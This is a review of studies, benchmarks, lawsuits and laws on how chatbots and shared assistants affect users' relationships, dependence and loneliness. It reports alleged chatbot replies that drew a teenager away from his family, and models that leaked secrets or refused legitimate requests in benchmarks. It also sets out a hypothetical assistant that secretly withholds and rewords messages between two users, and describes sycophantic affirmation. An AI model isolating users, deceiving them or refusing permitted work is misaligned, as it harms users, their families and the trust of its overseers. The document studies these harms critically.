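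In the Google DeepMind trial, participants spent 15 to 20 minutes a day talking to a chatbot about subjects such as setting boundaries or repairing a strained relationship. By the end, people in two of the three groups felt less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice. One group's chatbot kept no information about them, and the other's remembered earlier conversations. The third group's chatbot had a summary of a long questionnaire they had filled in, and their comfort with asking friends and experts held steady. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot drawing on a questionnaire feels more mechanical than one that remembers earlier conversations, so people are less likely to treat it as a substitute for a person. That doesn't explain why comfort also fell with the chatbot that remembered nothing. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the fall could also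 come from spending five days thinking about difficult relationships.

### Taking the assistant away

Zhao and colleagues ran the most direct test of what an assistant displaces, because one of their groups went without AI. They recruited Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services for 14 days in one group and for one day in the other. The researchers also checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

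Compared with the one-day group, the people who stopped for two weeks became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations. They also reported more contact in person (0.18) and more support from others (0.10). The difference in time spent socializing was not significant on average but grew as the days passed. Working time did not change detectably. In a survey two weeks after the trial, the two-week group was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations.

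These people had not been using ChatGPT as a companion. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84 per cent of them, and only 3.2 per cent of the conversations they shared concerned relationships or personal reflection. When Zhao and colleagues asked the two-week group how their social lives had changed, 7.7 per cent of the answers mentioned asking other people for help instead of AI. Some had asked relatives for recipes or thought through ideas with colleagues. This resembles the case of the father whose assistant fixes his phone.

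Several features of the trial could have exaggerated the effect. Participants knew what they had given up, and people who agree to a challenge may make an effort to fill the time well. Those who stopped for two weeks earned an $80 bonus, while those who stopped for one day earned $5.71. This may be partly why only 74 per cent of the one-day group completed the final survey, compared with 86 per cent of the others, though correcting for the uneven dropout gave similar results. The trial also left out people unwilling to give up AI for $40 a week, who may be the most dependent users. And 42 per cent of the answers described little or no change in people's social lives.

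### Heavy users and lonely users

A small average effect could hide a large one on a few people. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, participants who chatted longest each day ended up lonelier, socialised less, and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers accounted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to chat, so the chatting may not have caused these differences. For example, someone whose friend moved away during the second week might become lonelier and also chat more.

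Zhao and colleagues found that people who had held their ChatGPT accounts longer benefited more from stopping, but daily use made no difference to the benefit. If long daily use caused the loneliness, the heaviest users should have benefited most. The finding doesn't settle whether it did, because people estimated their own daily use and everyone in the trial used ChatGPT fairly often.

The evidence on people with few social ties is also mixed. In the three-week trial of sycophancy, people with weak social networks were no more affected than others on the main outcomes, such as whom they would ask for advice. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that flattery can affect ordinary users as well as vulnerable ones. But in the MIT and OpenAI trial, personal conversations reduced socializing among people who already socialized little.

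Kirk and colleagues checked each person's answers over the month for a pattern that resembles early dependence, in which people became sadder about ending their conversations while enjoying them less. About 23 per cent of participants fitted it. Using relationship-seeking models instead of the colder versions led roughly one more person in 23 to fit the pattern, and one more in 11 when the conversations were also emotional, as they would be in a companion app. The pattern is not a diagnosis, and some people would fit it by chance over four weeks.

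### Why surveys make companions look worse or better than they are

Surveys reach people who really use companion apps, but they can't easily separate the effects of an app from the reasons people downloaded it. Suppose 200 people in a town of 1,000 are lonely. Half of them use a companion app, as do a tenth of everyone else. Then 100 of the app's 180 users are lonely, or 56 per cent, compared with 12 per cent of the 820 people who don't use it. A survey would find a strong link between the app and loneliness, even if the app hadn't made anyone lonely.

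The app could even be helping. If 20 of its lonely users stopped being lonely, 44 per cent of its users would still be lonely, more than three times the rate among everyone else. A survey of current users could also make an app look better than it is, because it misses people who tried the app, felt worse and deleted it.

*Chatbot Companionship* (2024), a survey of active users of companion chatbots, found that heavier users had smaller social networks. The study doesn't show whether they saw fewer people because of the chatbot or turned to it because they had few people to see. It found no direct link between session length and loneliness. Compulsive or harmful use was highest in two groups, moderate users who were lonely and dependent users who felt fulfilled.

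In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed the same Character.AI users twice, about a year apart, which helps because the first survey shows how they were doing at the start. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to use them more for companionship a year later, even if companionship had not been their main purpose. Those who were more engaged at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being.

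Zhang and colleagues interpret this as companions displacing human contact, but they measured time with other people only in the second survey, so they can't show that it had fallen. A user whose marriage ended between the surveys might have less company, lower well-being and more reason to chat. The link was also weak, since someone whose use was one standard deviation more intense would have well-being only about 0.02 standard deviations lower through less time with other people. Only 439 of the 1,182 people answered the second survey, and they had begun with lower well-being and less intensive use than those who did not return.

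### How common reliance is

Estimates of how many people rely on chatbots for company vary widely, mainly because researchers count different things. A study of more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, which Zhao and colleagues cite, classified 1.9 per cent of messages as being about relationships or personal reflection. In the survey that Kirk and colleagues gave their British participants before the trial, 33 per cent had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Eight per cent did so weekly and 4 per cent daily.

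These figures are consistent. If a third of users each devoted 6 per cent of their messages to their relationships, such messages would make up 2 per cent of the total. A survey counts someone who asked about a break-up once, whereas a message count gives most weight to heavy users, who often write about work. Neither figure measures reliance directly, and neither would include a woman who asks ChatGPT for recipes she used to get from her mother.

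The same British survey found that people seeking company mostly used general assistants, and only 5 per cent of participants had used an app designed for companionship. Such apps seem to be much more popular with teenagers. Zhang and colleagues cite a national survey in which about three-quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion, and more than half used one at least a few times a month. However, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a survey of 1,060 teenagers in which only 12 per cent used companions for emotional or mental health support.

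Participants' behaviour may be more revealing than their self-reports. At the end of the British trial, they could finish immediately or spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44 per cent said goodbye. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of people who had talked to the AI only once. Some of this is surely politeness, but those who said goodbye had also reported more sadness at the end of their conversations, 66 points out of 100 compared with 36 for those who did not.

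Nguyen and colleagues found a high rate of overreliance, but they studied conversations donated by users of companion apps. The rate among all chatbot users is probably far lower.

General assistants may also be becoming more like companions. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on how relationship-seeking they were, and the scores rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model was a little less relationship-seeking than the version people in the trial became most attached to.

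### Replacement or support

Companion apps may replace human contact or support people who don't have enough of it. In their essay on socioaffective alignment, Kirk and colleagues describe a conflict within the user, who may want an AI's company and also want to stay close to other people. They quote a blogger who fell in love with a chatbot and enjoyed talking to it "more than 99% of people". If such a man stops seeing his friends, the app has satisfied his wish for its company but made it harder for him to stay close to other people.

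The case that companion apps support their users rests mainly on short-term relief. De Freitas and colleagues, who audited the farewells, had found in earlier work that companions can reduce loneliness because people feel heard. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, talking to a companion eased loneliness more than watching YouTube, keeping a journal or using a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. Students who used a wellness companion for six weeks also reported better well-being than a comparison group with no app.

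A stranger is a low standard, though, and a person may do better over a longer period. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes another experiment, in which people texted every day with either a companion or a randomly chosen peer. Texting with a peer reduced loneliness more, although the peers had briefly met in person first, which may account for some of the difference. This is evidence against settling for an app when someone could join a club or ring an old friend, but it is less relevant to someone awake at three in the morning with nobody to text.

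The case that AI replaces other people is strongest for users who already have others to turn to. When Zhao and colleagues took AI away, people saw more of each other, which was possible only because they already had people to see. The trials by Ibrahim and Akbulut and their colleagues also show that people can become more inclined to seek advice from AI, or less comfortable asking other people for it, within weeks or even days. None of this proves that companion apps have the same effect, but an app built for friendship seems more likely to take a friend's place than an assistant people mostly use for work.

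The two sides disagree most about people with few ties. *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) reports that companions reduce feelings of isolation most among people with small social networks or social anxiety, and that some users rehearse ways of coping with stress. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) agrees that companions can be very useful to isolated people, but cites research in which heavy, dependent use displaced human contact and worsened loneliness, particularly among people who lacked support. Both may be right, even about users whose first chats with a companion could look identical. One shy student might practise a difficult conversation with a companion and later have it with a flatmate, while another might find the practice so much more pleasant that he never talks to his flatmate about it.

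A better test would repeat the trial by Zhao and colleagues with regular users of companion apps, and compare people who have close friends with people who don't. It would need great care, because suddenly losing a companion can hurt. When Replika removed erotic role-play from its app, users described something like grief. Researchers could instead leave the companion in place and vary whether it encourages people to see their friends, or whether it tries to keep them talking when they say goodbye.

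Researchers should also ask users' friends. Zhang and colleagues point out that when someone gives their time to a companion, a partner or relative loses that person's company. A husband might report that his evenings are less lonely even though his wife's have become lonelier, and every study described here would have recorded only his answer. A companion would have to please more than one person if, as Zhang and colleagues suggest it could, it joined conversations between users and their partners, relatives or friends and helped them do things together.

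## Assistants that serve several people at once

A companion that joined a couple's conversations would have to please two people who sometimes want different things. Mathematical work on this problem starts from a simpler one, in which a system serves one person and has to find out what she wants.

### Assistance games with one person and with several

In an assistance game, a robot, which can stand for any AI system, learns what a person wants by observing her actions, and both score points when she gets what she wants. Because they share a score, she gains by teaching the robot well. When she shows it how to tidy the kitchen, she might open every cupboard to show what belongs there, which she wouldn't do if she were tidying alone.

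*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extended the game to several people. Each person has a private reward function, and the robot has to infer these functions from what people do. A *welfare function* then combines the rewards into one objective, for example by adding them up or by counting only the reward of whoever is worst off. One plan for Friday might give two flatmates 9 and 2 points, and another might give them 5 each. Adding favours the first plan by 11 to 10, while counting only the worst-off person favours the second by 5 to 2.

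Once people want different things, they no longer share the robot's score, and each may gain by misleading it. A follow-up of the same name by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) works this out for a common learning method, in which the robot matches the average of what people demonstrate. Someone who wants the robot to end up at a particular target should demonstrate

N × target − (the sum of everyone else's demonstrations)

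where N is the number of people. Suppose one flatmate likes 22 degrees, the other likes 18, and their assistant sets the average of the temperatures they choose. Honest choices give 20. If the first flatmate chooses 2 × 22 − 18 = 26, she gets her 22. The other can reply with 2 × 18 − 26 = 10. On a dial that runs from 10 to 30, they end up at opposite ends and the flat is back at 20 degrees, but the assistant no longer knows what either of them likes.

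Something similar happened to Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. It learned from users' messages, and within a day pranksters had sent it so many extreme ones that it was mixing racist remarks into its tweets.

A better way of combining preferences can't solve this in general. Fickinger and colleagues apply a theorem that the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in the 1970s to cases where people care mainly about what the robot does later, rather than about their own demonstrations. In those cases, any rule that doesn't involve chance leaves room for strategic behaviour if it allows more than two outcomes and doesn't let one person decide. Simple preferences along a single scale are an exception. If three flatmates set their thermostat to the middle of their three choices, none of them can gain by exaggerating. But most of what people want from an assistant can't be placed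 on a single scale.

The follow-up proposes discouraging exaggeration by giving people's choices direct consequences. If the flatmates have to live with the temperatures they choose for a month before the assistant takes over, someone who likes 22 degrees but asks for 26 will spend that month too warm. In an example with three voters and three options, a third of possible preferences leave room for manipulation when voting has no direct consequences for the voter. The share falls to a ninth when people care as much about those consequences as about the assistant's choice.

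Neither paper models the relationships between the people. A friendship could count as part of the state of the world, and a robot that knew the flatmates valued it would protect it. But each person's reward function stays fixed, so the game cannot represent two flatmates who fall out and stop wanting to eat together. It also leaves out how a month of exaggerated thermostat settings affects what they think of each other.

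### How current models handle conflicting users

The benchmark by Yang and colleagues puts 26 language models in charge of requests from simulated employees of a company. Each employee has a private session with the model, which reads everything they submit and sends each of them an update about their own requests. There are three tasks:

- In the instruction task, employees of different rank give the model conflicting orders. A chief executive might halt a project that an engineer wants to continue, and the model has to follow the higher authority.
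- In the privacy task, the model guards information such as salaries. It should answer the personnel director and refuse everyone else, including people who falsely claim permission.
- In the meeting task, the model has to find a time that suits everyone, and may have to ask people when they are free.

| Model | Instructions carried out | Secrets kept | Authorised requests served | Meetings arranged |
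|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 92 | 98 | 93 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93 | 91 | 84 | 69 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92 | 98 | 75 | 73 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89 | 100 | 60 | 69 |

Conflict between employees made models less reliable. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out 94 per cent of instructions when employees agreed and 87 per cent when they didn't. It kept secrets almost perfectly, but often by refusing people who were entitled to an answer. Claude Sonnet 5 was more helpful, but its privacy score fell from 99.7 to 91.1 out of 100 over ten rounds of conversation.

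Models also have trouble keeping track of who wants what. Chat systems usually put every message under a single "user" role, so a person's name is only ordinary text. For four of the models, Yang and colleagues repeated the meeting task with one organiser, who answered for everyone from their calendars. With the same calendars, success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points. GPT-5.2, for example, went from 63 to 94 per cent when it had everyone's availability from the start.

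A company that saw these results would have a commercial reason to prefer one spokesperson per household. That could be good for the household if the flatmates talk things over and one of them tells the assistant what they decided. It could also mean the assistant listens only to whichever partner set up the account. The simulated employees have no relationships outside the task, so the benchmark can't show which is more likely.

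### Loyalty to one side

Assistants also deal with several people while representing only one of them. Li and Shi (2026) tested 13 models on such cases in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*. In one, the model sells a used car for an owner who would accept $12,000 but wants to keep that secret. Another language model plays the buyer, who probes, flatters and invents deadlines.

The test counts six kinds of failure. The model may reveal a secret, give in to pressure, hint that the owner is keen to sell, put a secret into a document, or expose a third party's confidences. The sixth is refusing the owner's reasonable requests, which the test counts so that a model can't score well by refusing everything.

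Nine models failed in less than a fifth of cases. Three failed in 54 to 75 per cent, mostly by refusing legitimate requests, and one was in between. Li and Shi tried extra instructions and further training, but these mostly reduced leaks while increasing refusals, or the reverse. With the extra instructions, a model mistook its own principal for the other party and refused to help in 9 of 12 test cases. Labelling each message with the reader's role reduced this to 3. Human buyers might extract more information than the simulated ones did. One of the two researchers works for Pine AI, which sells an agent that handles phone disputes for customers.

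The extra instructions tell the model to treat the other party as a stranger whose identity it can't check, and to regard urgency and appeals to reasonableness as tactics. That makes sense for selling a car, but suppose the other party is the user's sister, who urgently wants to talk about their father's care. An assistant following the same instructions would treat her as an opponent, and she might well blame the user. The developer's instructions would be enough to cause this wedge-driving, without any training on ratings. Nobody appears to have tested the instructions on relatives, and the benchmark's score doesn't include what the other party thinks of the principal afterwards.

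### Documented effects on relationships

Chen and colleagues reviewed 58 studies and identified 118 cases of risk, 94 of which rest on evidence collected in the studies themselves. Most of the effects on relationships came from people reading each other's records.

On shared accounts, people left out sensitive details, deleted their histories or moved to private accounts because someone else might look. Other members checked the histories to see whether people were following the rules. Some private prompts about a disagreement were later used in a confrontation between the people involved. In families, parents read their children's conversations, screened their prompts or made them ask permission.

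Assistants also caused trouble more directly. Some voice assistants revealed what one user had told them in confidence when another user asked about the same conversation. In another case, an impostor got an agent to spread false claims about someone.

Chen and colleagues looked only for risks, so their counts don't show how common these effects are or whether the benefits of sharing outweigh them. In the cases of monitoring and confrontation, the assistant only kept records, and people used them to do the damage. The review describes no assistant that strained a relationship and then scored higher because it had fewer conflicts to settle.

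### What private channels make possible

If shared records lead to confrontations, developers have a good reason to give each person a private channel. But the assistant may then be the only one with access to what both people said. Suppose Maya and Tom, who run the café, each talk to their assistant privately.

Tom asks the assistant to find out whether Maya would agree to close on Mondays. The assistant predicts a quarrel, so it never asks her and tells Tom she is busy. Later, Maya writes that she is sick of doing the accounts alone, and the assistant tells Tom she would welcome some help. When each of them mentions wanting to talk, it suggests waiting for a better moment and offers to sort things out itself. Each step spares them an argument that week, and both may rate the assistant highly. After a year, they hardly discuss the business with each other.

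Human mediators also withhold information and soften messages, often wisely. The worry is that an assistant would do this whenever doing so avoided a complaint. Researchers have observed parts of this pattern separately.

| Behaviour | Observed | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding | Models refuse to give people information they are entitled to | An assistant does this to prevent a quarrel |
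| Rephrasing | Suggested wording changes how people in a conversation see each other, often for the better | An assistant rewords messages to hide a disagreement |
| Discouraging contact | A chatbot trained on simulated ratings talked users out of bookings it couldn't make | An assistant keeps two of its users apart so that fewer of their wishes conflict |

Group tests may also fail to predict what a model does in private. In tests by Yang and colleagues, GPT-5.2 leaked protected information in 32 per cent of conversations when it was alone with someone seeking it, and in none when legitimate users were present. Claude Sonnet 4.5's privacy score, by contrast, fell about three times as far over a conversation when other users were present.

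The closest experiment on private channels concerns *pre-mediation*, in which a mediator talks to each side alone before they meet. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, Bergen and Kraus (2026) had 38 students prepare to negotiate with two imaginary roommates about chores, guests and quiet hours. Twenty talked to an AI system for about ten minutes, and the others talked to professional mediators.

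Trust in the mediator rose by about the same amount in both groups. But 37 per cent of the AI's messages affirmed what the student had said, compared with 19 per cent of the human mediators' messages. Students' ratings of how important the disputed issues were rose slightly after they talked to the AI (by 0.20 points out of 5) and fell after they talked to a person (by 0.36). The AI may therefore have made students less willing to compromise. However, with so few people the difference could be partly chance, and no negotiation followed to test this.

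The AI also inferred students' preferences with about a third less error than the human mediators. It could use this knowledge to help students compromise or to manipulate them. In a second study, Bergen and Kraus told the system to challenge vague answers and ask how a roommate might see things, which reduced the share of affirming messages to 17 per cent.

### Evidence that AI can help people in conflict

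*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiments on AI mediation. They tested a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a group gave it their opinions on a social or political issue, and it drafted a statement that the whole group might endorse. The members criticised the draft, and the system revised it.

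The experiments involved 5,734 people. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. Disagreement fell in groups with AI mediation but not in groups that held discussions without a mediator. A citizens' assembly produced similar results.

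The developers trained the system to maximise the group's approval ratings, according to the fuller abstract in The Living Library's *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. This objective also rewards changing people's minds, and participants' views did converge. But the system worked more openly than Maya and Tom's assistant, because everyone judged the same statement and could object to it.

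People can endorse the same statement, on immigration for example, without having a good relationship. *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation.

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) studied a more heated situation. They had 164 people each play an online seller whose customer claims to have received the wrong basketball jersey, after each side has posted a bad review of the other. A language model always played the customer, and the seller had an AI mediator, a human mediator or none.

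The AI mediators reduced negative emotion significantly more than the human ones did, and they suggested more trade-offs. Weaker evidence suggests that they also led to better deals when the two sides cared about different things. The human mediators were novices recruited online, so the result is limited evidence about professionals. A single dispute with an invented customer also can't show whether people would slowly come to depend on the mediator, as they do in the story of the Corrupt Mediator. Still, the experiment shows that an AI can calm a quarrel while keeping both sides in the conversation.

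### Rules, disclosure and the original wishes

One remedy is to decide in advance how the assistant should settle conflicts. *MAP* (Lee, Choi and Mutlu, 2025) describes a system that collects everyone's preferences, looks for conflicts and applies a stated rule. In its office scenario, client meetings take priority over other uses of a room. In a care home, a robot serves residents in alphabetical order, which is clear but disadvantages people whose names come late in the alphabet. In a shared house, the housemates discuss the temperature and decide for themselves. They may find this less convenient, but it gives them a reason to keep talking to each other.

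A written rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. Yang and colleagues gave four models a list of who had authority, along with a procedure for resolving conflicts. Performance rose by 7 points for one model, fell by 6 for another and didn't clearly change for the other two. Ordinary software outside the model could enforce some rules, such as who may see a calendar, more reliably. Yang and colleagues warn against treating their ranking by seniority as a recommendation, and want users to be able to contest an assistant's decisions. Families and friends often have no agreed ranking.

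Another remedy is disclosure to everyone affected. The system by Lee and colleagues shows users which rules it considered, which conflicts it found and how it proposes to resolve them. For Maya and Tom, full disclosure would go too far, since revealing private prompts can start confrontations. A narrower rule would let users keep secrets but bar the assistant from creating its own. If Maya is planning a surprise party, the assistant needn't tell Tom. If it decides not to pass on his question about Mondays, it should tell him that Maya never received it. It could also mark any message it has reworded and let the sender approve the new version before delivery. These suggestions are untested, like most of the responses in the review by Chen and colleagues, who found a tested response for only 32 of their 118 cases.

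Developers could also measure satisfaction against what people wanted at the start. Hale and Gratch did this by having each seller divide 100 points among the disputed issues before the conversation, and they fixed the customer's points in advance.

| Wish | Customer's points | Average seller's points |
|---|---|---|
| To win on the refund | 57 | 39 |
| To have the other side's review removed | 16 | 30 |
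| To keep one's own review | 14 | 16 |
| To receive an apology | 13 | 15 |

Suppose the seller gives a full refund, and both sides withdraw their reviews and apologise. The customer then gets 86 points (57 + 16 + 13) and the seller gets 45 (30 + 15). If either walks away, both get zero. Unlike Ana and Ben's assistant, a mediator scored this way gains nothing by driving people apart. This scoring also doesn't require anyone to measure the relationship, as a path-specific objective would.

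It has other weaknesses. When Hale and Gratch asked for preferences again after the dispute, the two rankings correlated only moderately (0.58), so people's priorities may shift during a single conversation, or they may answer carelessly. Stating wishes in advance also gives people a new reason to misstate them. The 100-point limit stops a seller from exaggerating everything, but one who expects to keep the money could put all 100 points on the refund and earn a perfect score. A score of zero for walking away would also be wrong for someone with good reason to leave.

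The original wishes may therefore work better as a warning sign than as the assistant's reward. When Ana and Ben drifted apart, current satisfaction rose, but the assistant met a smaller share of the original wishes. A company that tracked both numbers could notice the gap and ask Ana whether she had meant to give up Sunday dinners with her brother.

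## Lawsuits, laws and company rules on isolation and dependence

No law yet requires a company to ask Ana that question. Courts and legislatures have been dealing with more urgent cases, in which people died or fell seriously ill after long conversations with a chatbot. In several, relatives allege that the chatbot first drew the person away from family and friends.

These allegations come from complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. A complaint gives one side's account, and that side's lawyers choose which messages to quote from what may be thousands. By early December 2026, no court had found a chatbot company liable in any of the cases described here.

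### Adam Raine's brother and mother

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide the following April. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their *First Amended Complaint*, written by the law firm Edelson PC, alleges that ChatGPT became his closest confidant and displaced his relationships with his family.

When Adam said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, ChatGPT allegedly replied that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see", while ChatGPT had seen everything. After he described a difficult talk with his mother about his mental health, ChatGPT allegedly said it was "honestly wise" not to open up to her about that kind of pain. It offered to help him work out who might be safest to talk to, or to "keep it just here, just us".

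These remarks suggest only that the chatbot understood him better than his brother and mother did. They contain no accusations, so a hostility filter would probably miss them. If the quotations are fair, they show both isolation and dependence.

But the complaint also says Adam told ChatGPT that he lived for his family. His parents' lawyers acknowledge that the chatbot repeatedly suggested he seek help, but object that it then kept the conversation going. They also say his use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 a day by April. As with the heavy users in the MIT and OpenAI trial, worsening health could have been a cause of the chatting as well as a result.

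The parents blame GPT-4o's design, citing its memory for intimate details, human-like manner, sycophancy, tendency to prolong conversations, and availability at any hour. They also allege that in May 2024 OpenAI stopped telling the model to refuse to discuss suicide and instead told it not to "change or quit the conversation". They say OpenAI did this to increase engagement and knew the risks. The sycophantic update that OpenAI withdrew can't explain Adam's conversations, because OpenAI released it two weeks after he died.

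OpenAI said publicly that it trains ChatGPT to direct people to crisis hotlines, but that some safeguards might fail in longer conversations, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). In its court answer that November, the company denied causing Adam's death, said that he had broken its terms of use, and said that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. Both sides could be right about the messages, because a chatbot can repeatedly recommend a hotline and also advise someone not to talk to his mother.

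### A mother who never used ChatGPT

In the lawsuit closest to an assistant driving a wedge between people, the estate of Suzanne Adams alleges that ChatGPT turned her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, against her over months of conversations. Soelberg killed her and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025. The estate says ChatGPT should have challenged his delusions and directed him to get help (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025). Adams had never used ChatGPT and, according to the lawsuit, could not protect herself "from a danger she could not see".

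Soelberg's estate is also suing OpenAI and says ChatGPT validated his belief that his mother was spying on him, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg let this case continue alongside the related one in state court. He reasoned that whether the model encourages harm to others is not necessarily the same question as whether it encourages self-harm.

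Representatives of both Soelberg and his mother blame ChatGPT. Even if they are right, this would not show that ChatGPT gained from the break between them, because only one of them used it and it didn't have to satisfy conflicting wishes. It is more likely that ChatGPT had learned to agree with the user, as in Mateo's case. A court would also have to consider whether Soelberg's illness would have turned him against his mother anyway.

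### Christian Faith Madison and Sewell Setzer

Christian Faith Madison, a 29-year-old accountant in Alabama, started using ChatGPT for emails and expenses in December 2024 and died by suicide the following June. Her family sued in California in June 2026 (Dupré, 2026, *Lawsuit Alleges That ChatGPT Encouraged Suicide of Woman Who Walked Into Traffic*). The lawyers claim that ChatGPT isolated her from others, professed to understand her better than any human could, and convinced her that it was "her friend, her love and eventually her God" (AL.com, 2026, *ChatGPT convinced an Alabama woman to end her life*).

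They blame a rushed release and a design that put engagement first. OpenAI did not reply to Dupré's request for comment. *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Contributed to Alabama Woman's Suicide* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, classifies the case as one where ChatGPT's use "directly led to harm", though no court has made that finding.

The oldest of the four cases is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which Megan Garcia filed in Florida in 2024 after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She alleged that he withdrew to his bedroom and left his school basketball team as he became absorbed in Character.AI. She blamed characters that passed themselves off as real people, including a therapist and a lover.

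Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output as speech. The judge rejected this argument and let most of the claims proceed, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), but she said only that she was not prepared to treat the output as speech at that early stage. According to an article on Mondaq, the parties settled before the court reached the merits, so the court made no finding on whether the app drew Sewell away from anyone.

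| Case | Alleged effect on ties | Alleged design cause | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raine | Chatbot displaced brother and mother as confidants | Memory, human-like manner, sycophancy, prolonged conversations | Undecided |
| Adams estate | Chatbot turned a son against his mother | Failure to challenge his delusions | Undecided |
| Madison | Chatbot isolated a woman from other people | Rushed release, engagement put first, sycophancy | Undecided |
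| Garcia | Boy withdrew from family and team | Characters posing as real people | Settled |

### What the courts will have to decide

The Raines' case is now part of a larger proceeding. In November 2025, the Social Media Victims Law Center (2025) and a partner organisation announced seven suits alleging that GPT-4o had isolated people from their human relationships. A California judge has since grouped such cases as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). There were 33 by 1 December 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead them in August 2026.

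Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents several of the plaintiffs, alleges in three more suits that ChatGPT exploited people's vulnerabilities to make them dependent. Not all of these suits are about isolation. The one over 15-year-old Mathias Habib, for example, centres on philosophical conversations that allegedly convinced him life was suffering.

State governments are also suing. Florida sued in June 2026 (Florida Attorney General, *Complaint*, 2026), and eight more states followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making false claims about safety. The states cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to increase engagement and build dependency. A state can sue over misleading safety claims without proving that a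 particular person lost a particular friend, so its case is easier to prove than a family's.

Under California's law on defective products, a family can win by showing that a product's design was defective and that the defect was a substantial factor in causing the harm. A design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the risks of the design outweighed its benefits. A court could therefore hold OpenAI liable without establishing that training rewarded the chatbot for isolating people, which is the mechanism that matters most for a shared assistant.

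The cases may still produce evidence about that mechanism. Before a trial, each side can demand documents from the other, and the families' lawyers will presumably ask which ratings OpenAI trained on and how it chose between versions. Outside researchers have had almost no access to these records.

### What companion laws require

Legislators have moved faster than the courts. The table compares what five sets of rules require or forbid on dependence and personal ties.

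| Rules | Whom they protect | Main requirements or bans | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's AI companion law, in force since November 2025 | Users of any age | Notice at the start, and every three hours, that the companion is not human; a procedure for signs of self-harm | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day |
| California's SB 243, in force since January 2026 | All users, with extra rules for known minors | Notice if a reasonable person might think the chatbot was human; a crisis procedure; for minors, a reminder every three hours to take a break | Injured people can sue |
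| Washington State's HB 2225, passed in 2026, effective in 2027 | Mainly minors, for the rules on manipulation | No output designed to promote isolation from family or friends; no feigned distress when a user tries to leave | State consumer protection law |
| China's draft measures on human-like interactive AI, December 2025 | All users, with extra rules for minors and the elderly | No services that damage interpersonal relationships; no design aimed at replacing social contact; a reminder after two hours | Regulators |
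| EU AI Act, Article 5, in force since February 2025 | Anyone | No manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm | Fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover |

The laws in New York and California rely heavily on notices. Notices may help a child who believes that a character is alive, but Madison's lawyers don't allege that she mistook ChatGPT for a person. Warning labels did little to reduce the effect of sycophantic advice, and a reminder to take a break doesn't address whether the user has anyone to see during it. An earlier version of SB 243 would have barred companies from using unpredictable rewards to increase engagement, but legislators removed that clause before passing the bill.

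Washington's law comes much closer to covering the conduct that families describe in court. It also covers some of the tactics that De Freitas and colleagues found in their audit of farewells. A companion that pleads with a 15-year-old not to leave would probably break the law. A companion that hints it has one more thing to say is less clearly covered, because it isn't feigning distress.

The word "designed" could cause difficulties when a model learns from ratings to discourage users from seeing friends, because the company could argue that nobody designed it to do so. If the company had written an instruction to that effect, the design would be plain. China's draft has the same weakness where it bans replacing social contact as a design goal. Its separate ban on services that damage relationships does not depend on a goal, but it is so broad that officials could apply it to a chatbot that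 set a son against his mother or to one that helped a woman file for divorce.

The EU's ban handles this problem better. It applies to techniques "with the objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour, and under the law's introductory text, a company need not have intended the harm. The ban also covers harm to another person or a group, so it could in principle protect someone like Suzanne Adams, who never used the product. But its conditions are demanding. The system must use a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique, the technique must appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, and the harm must be significant.

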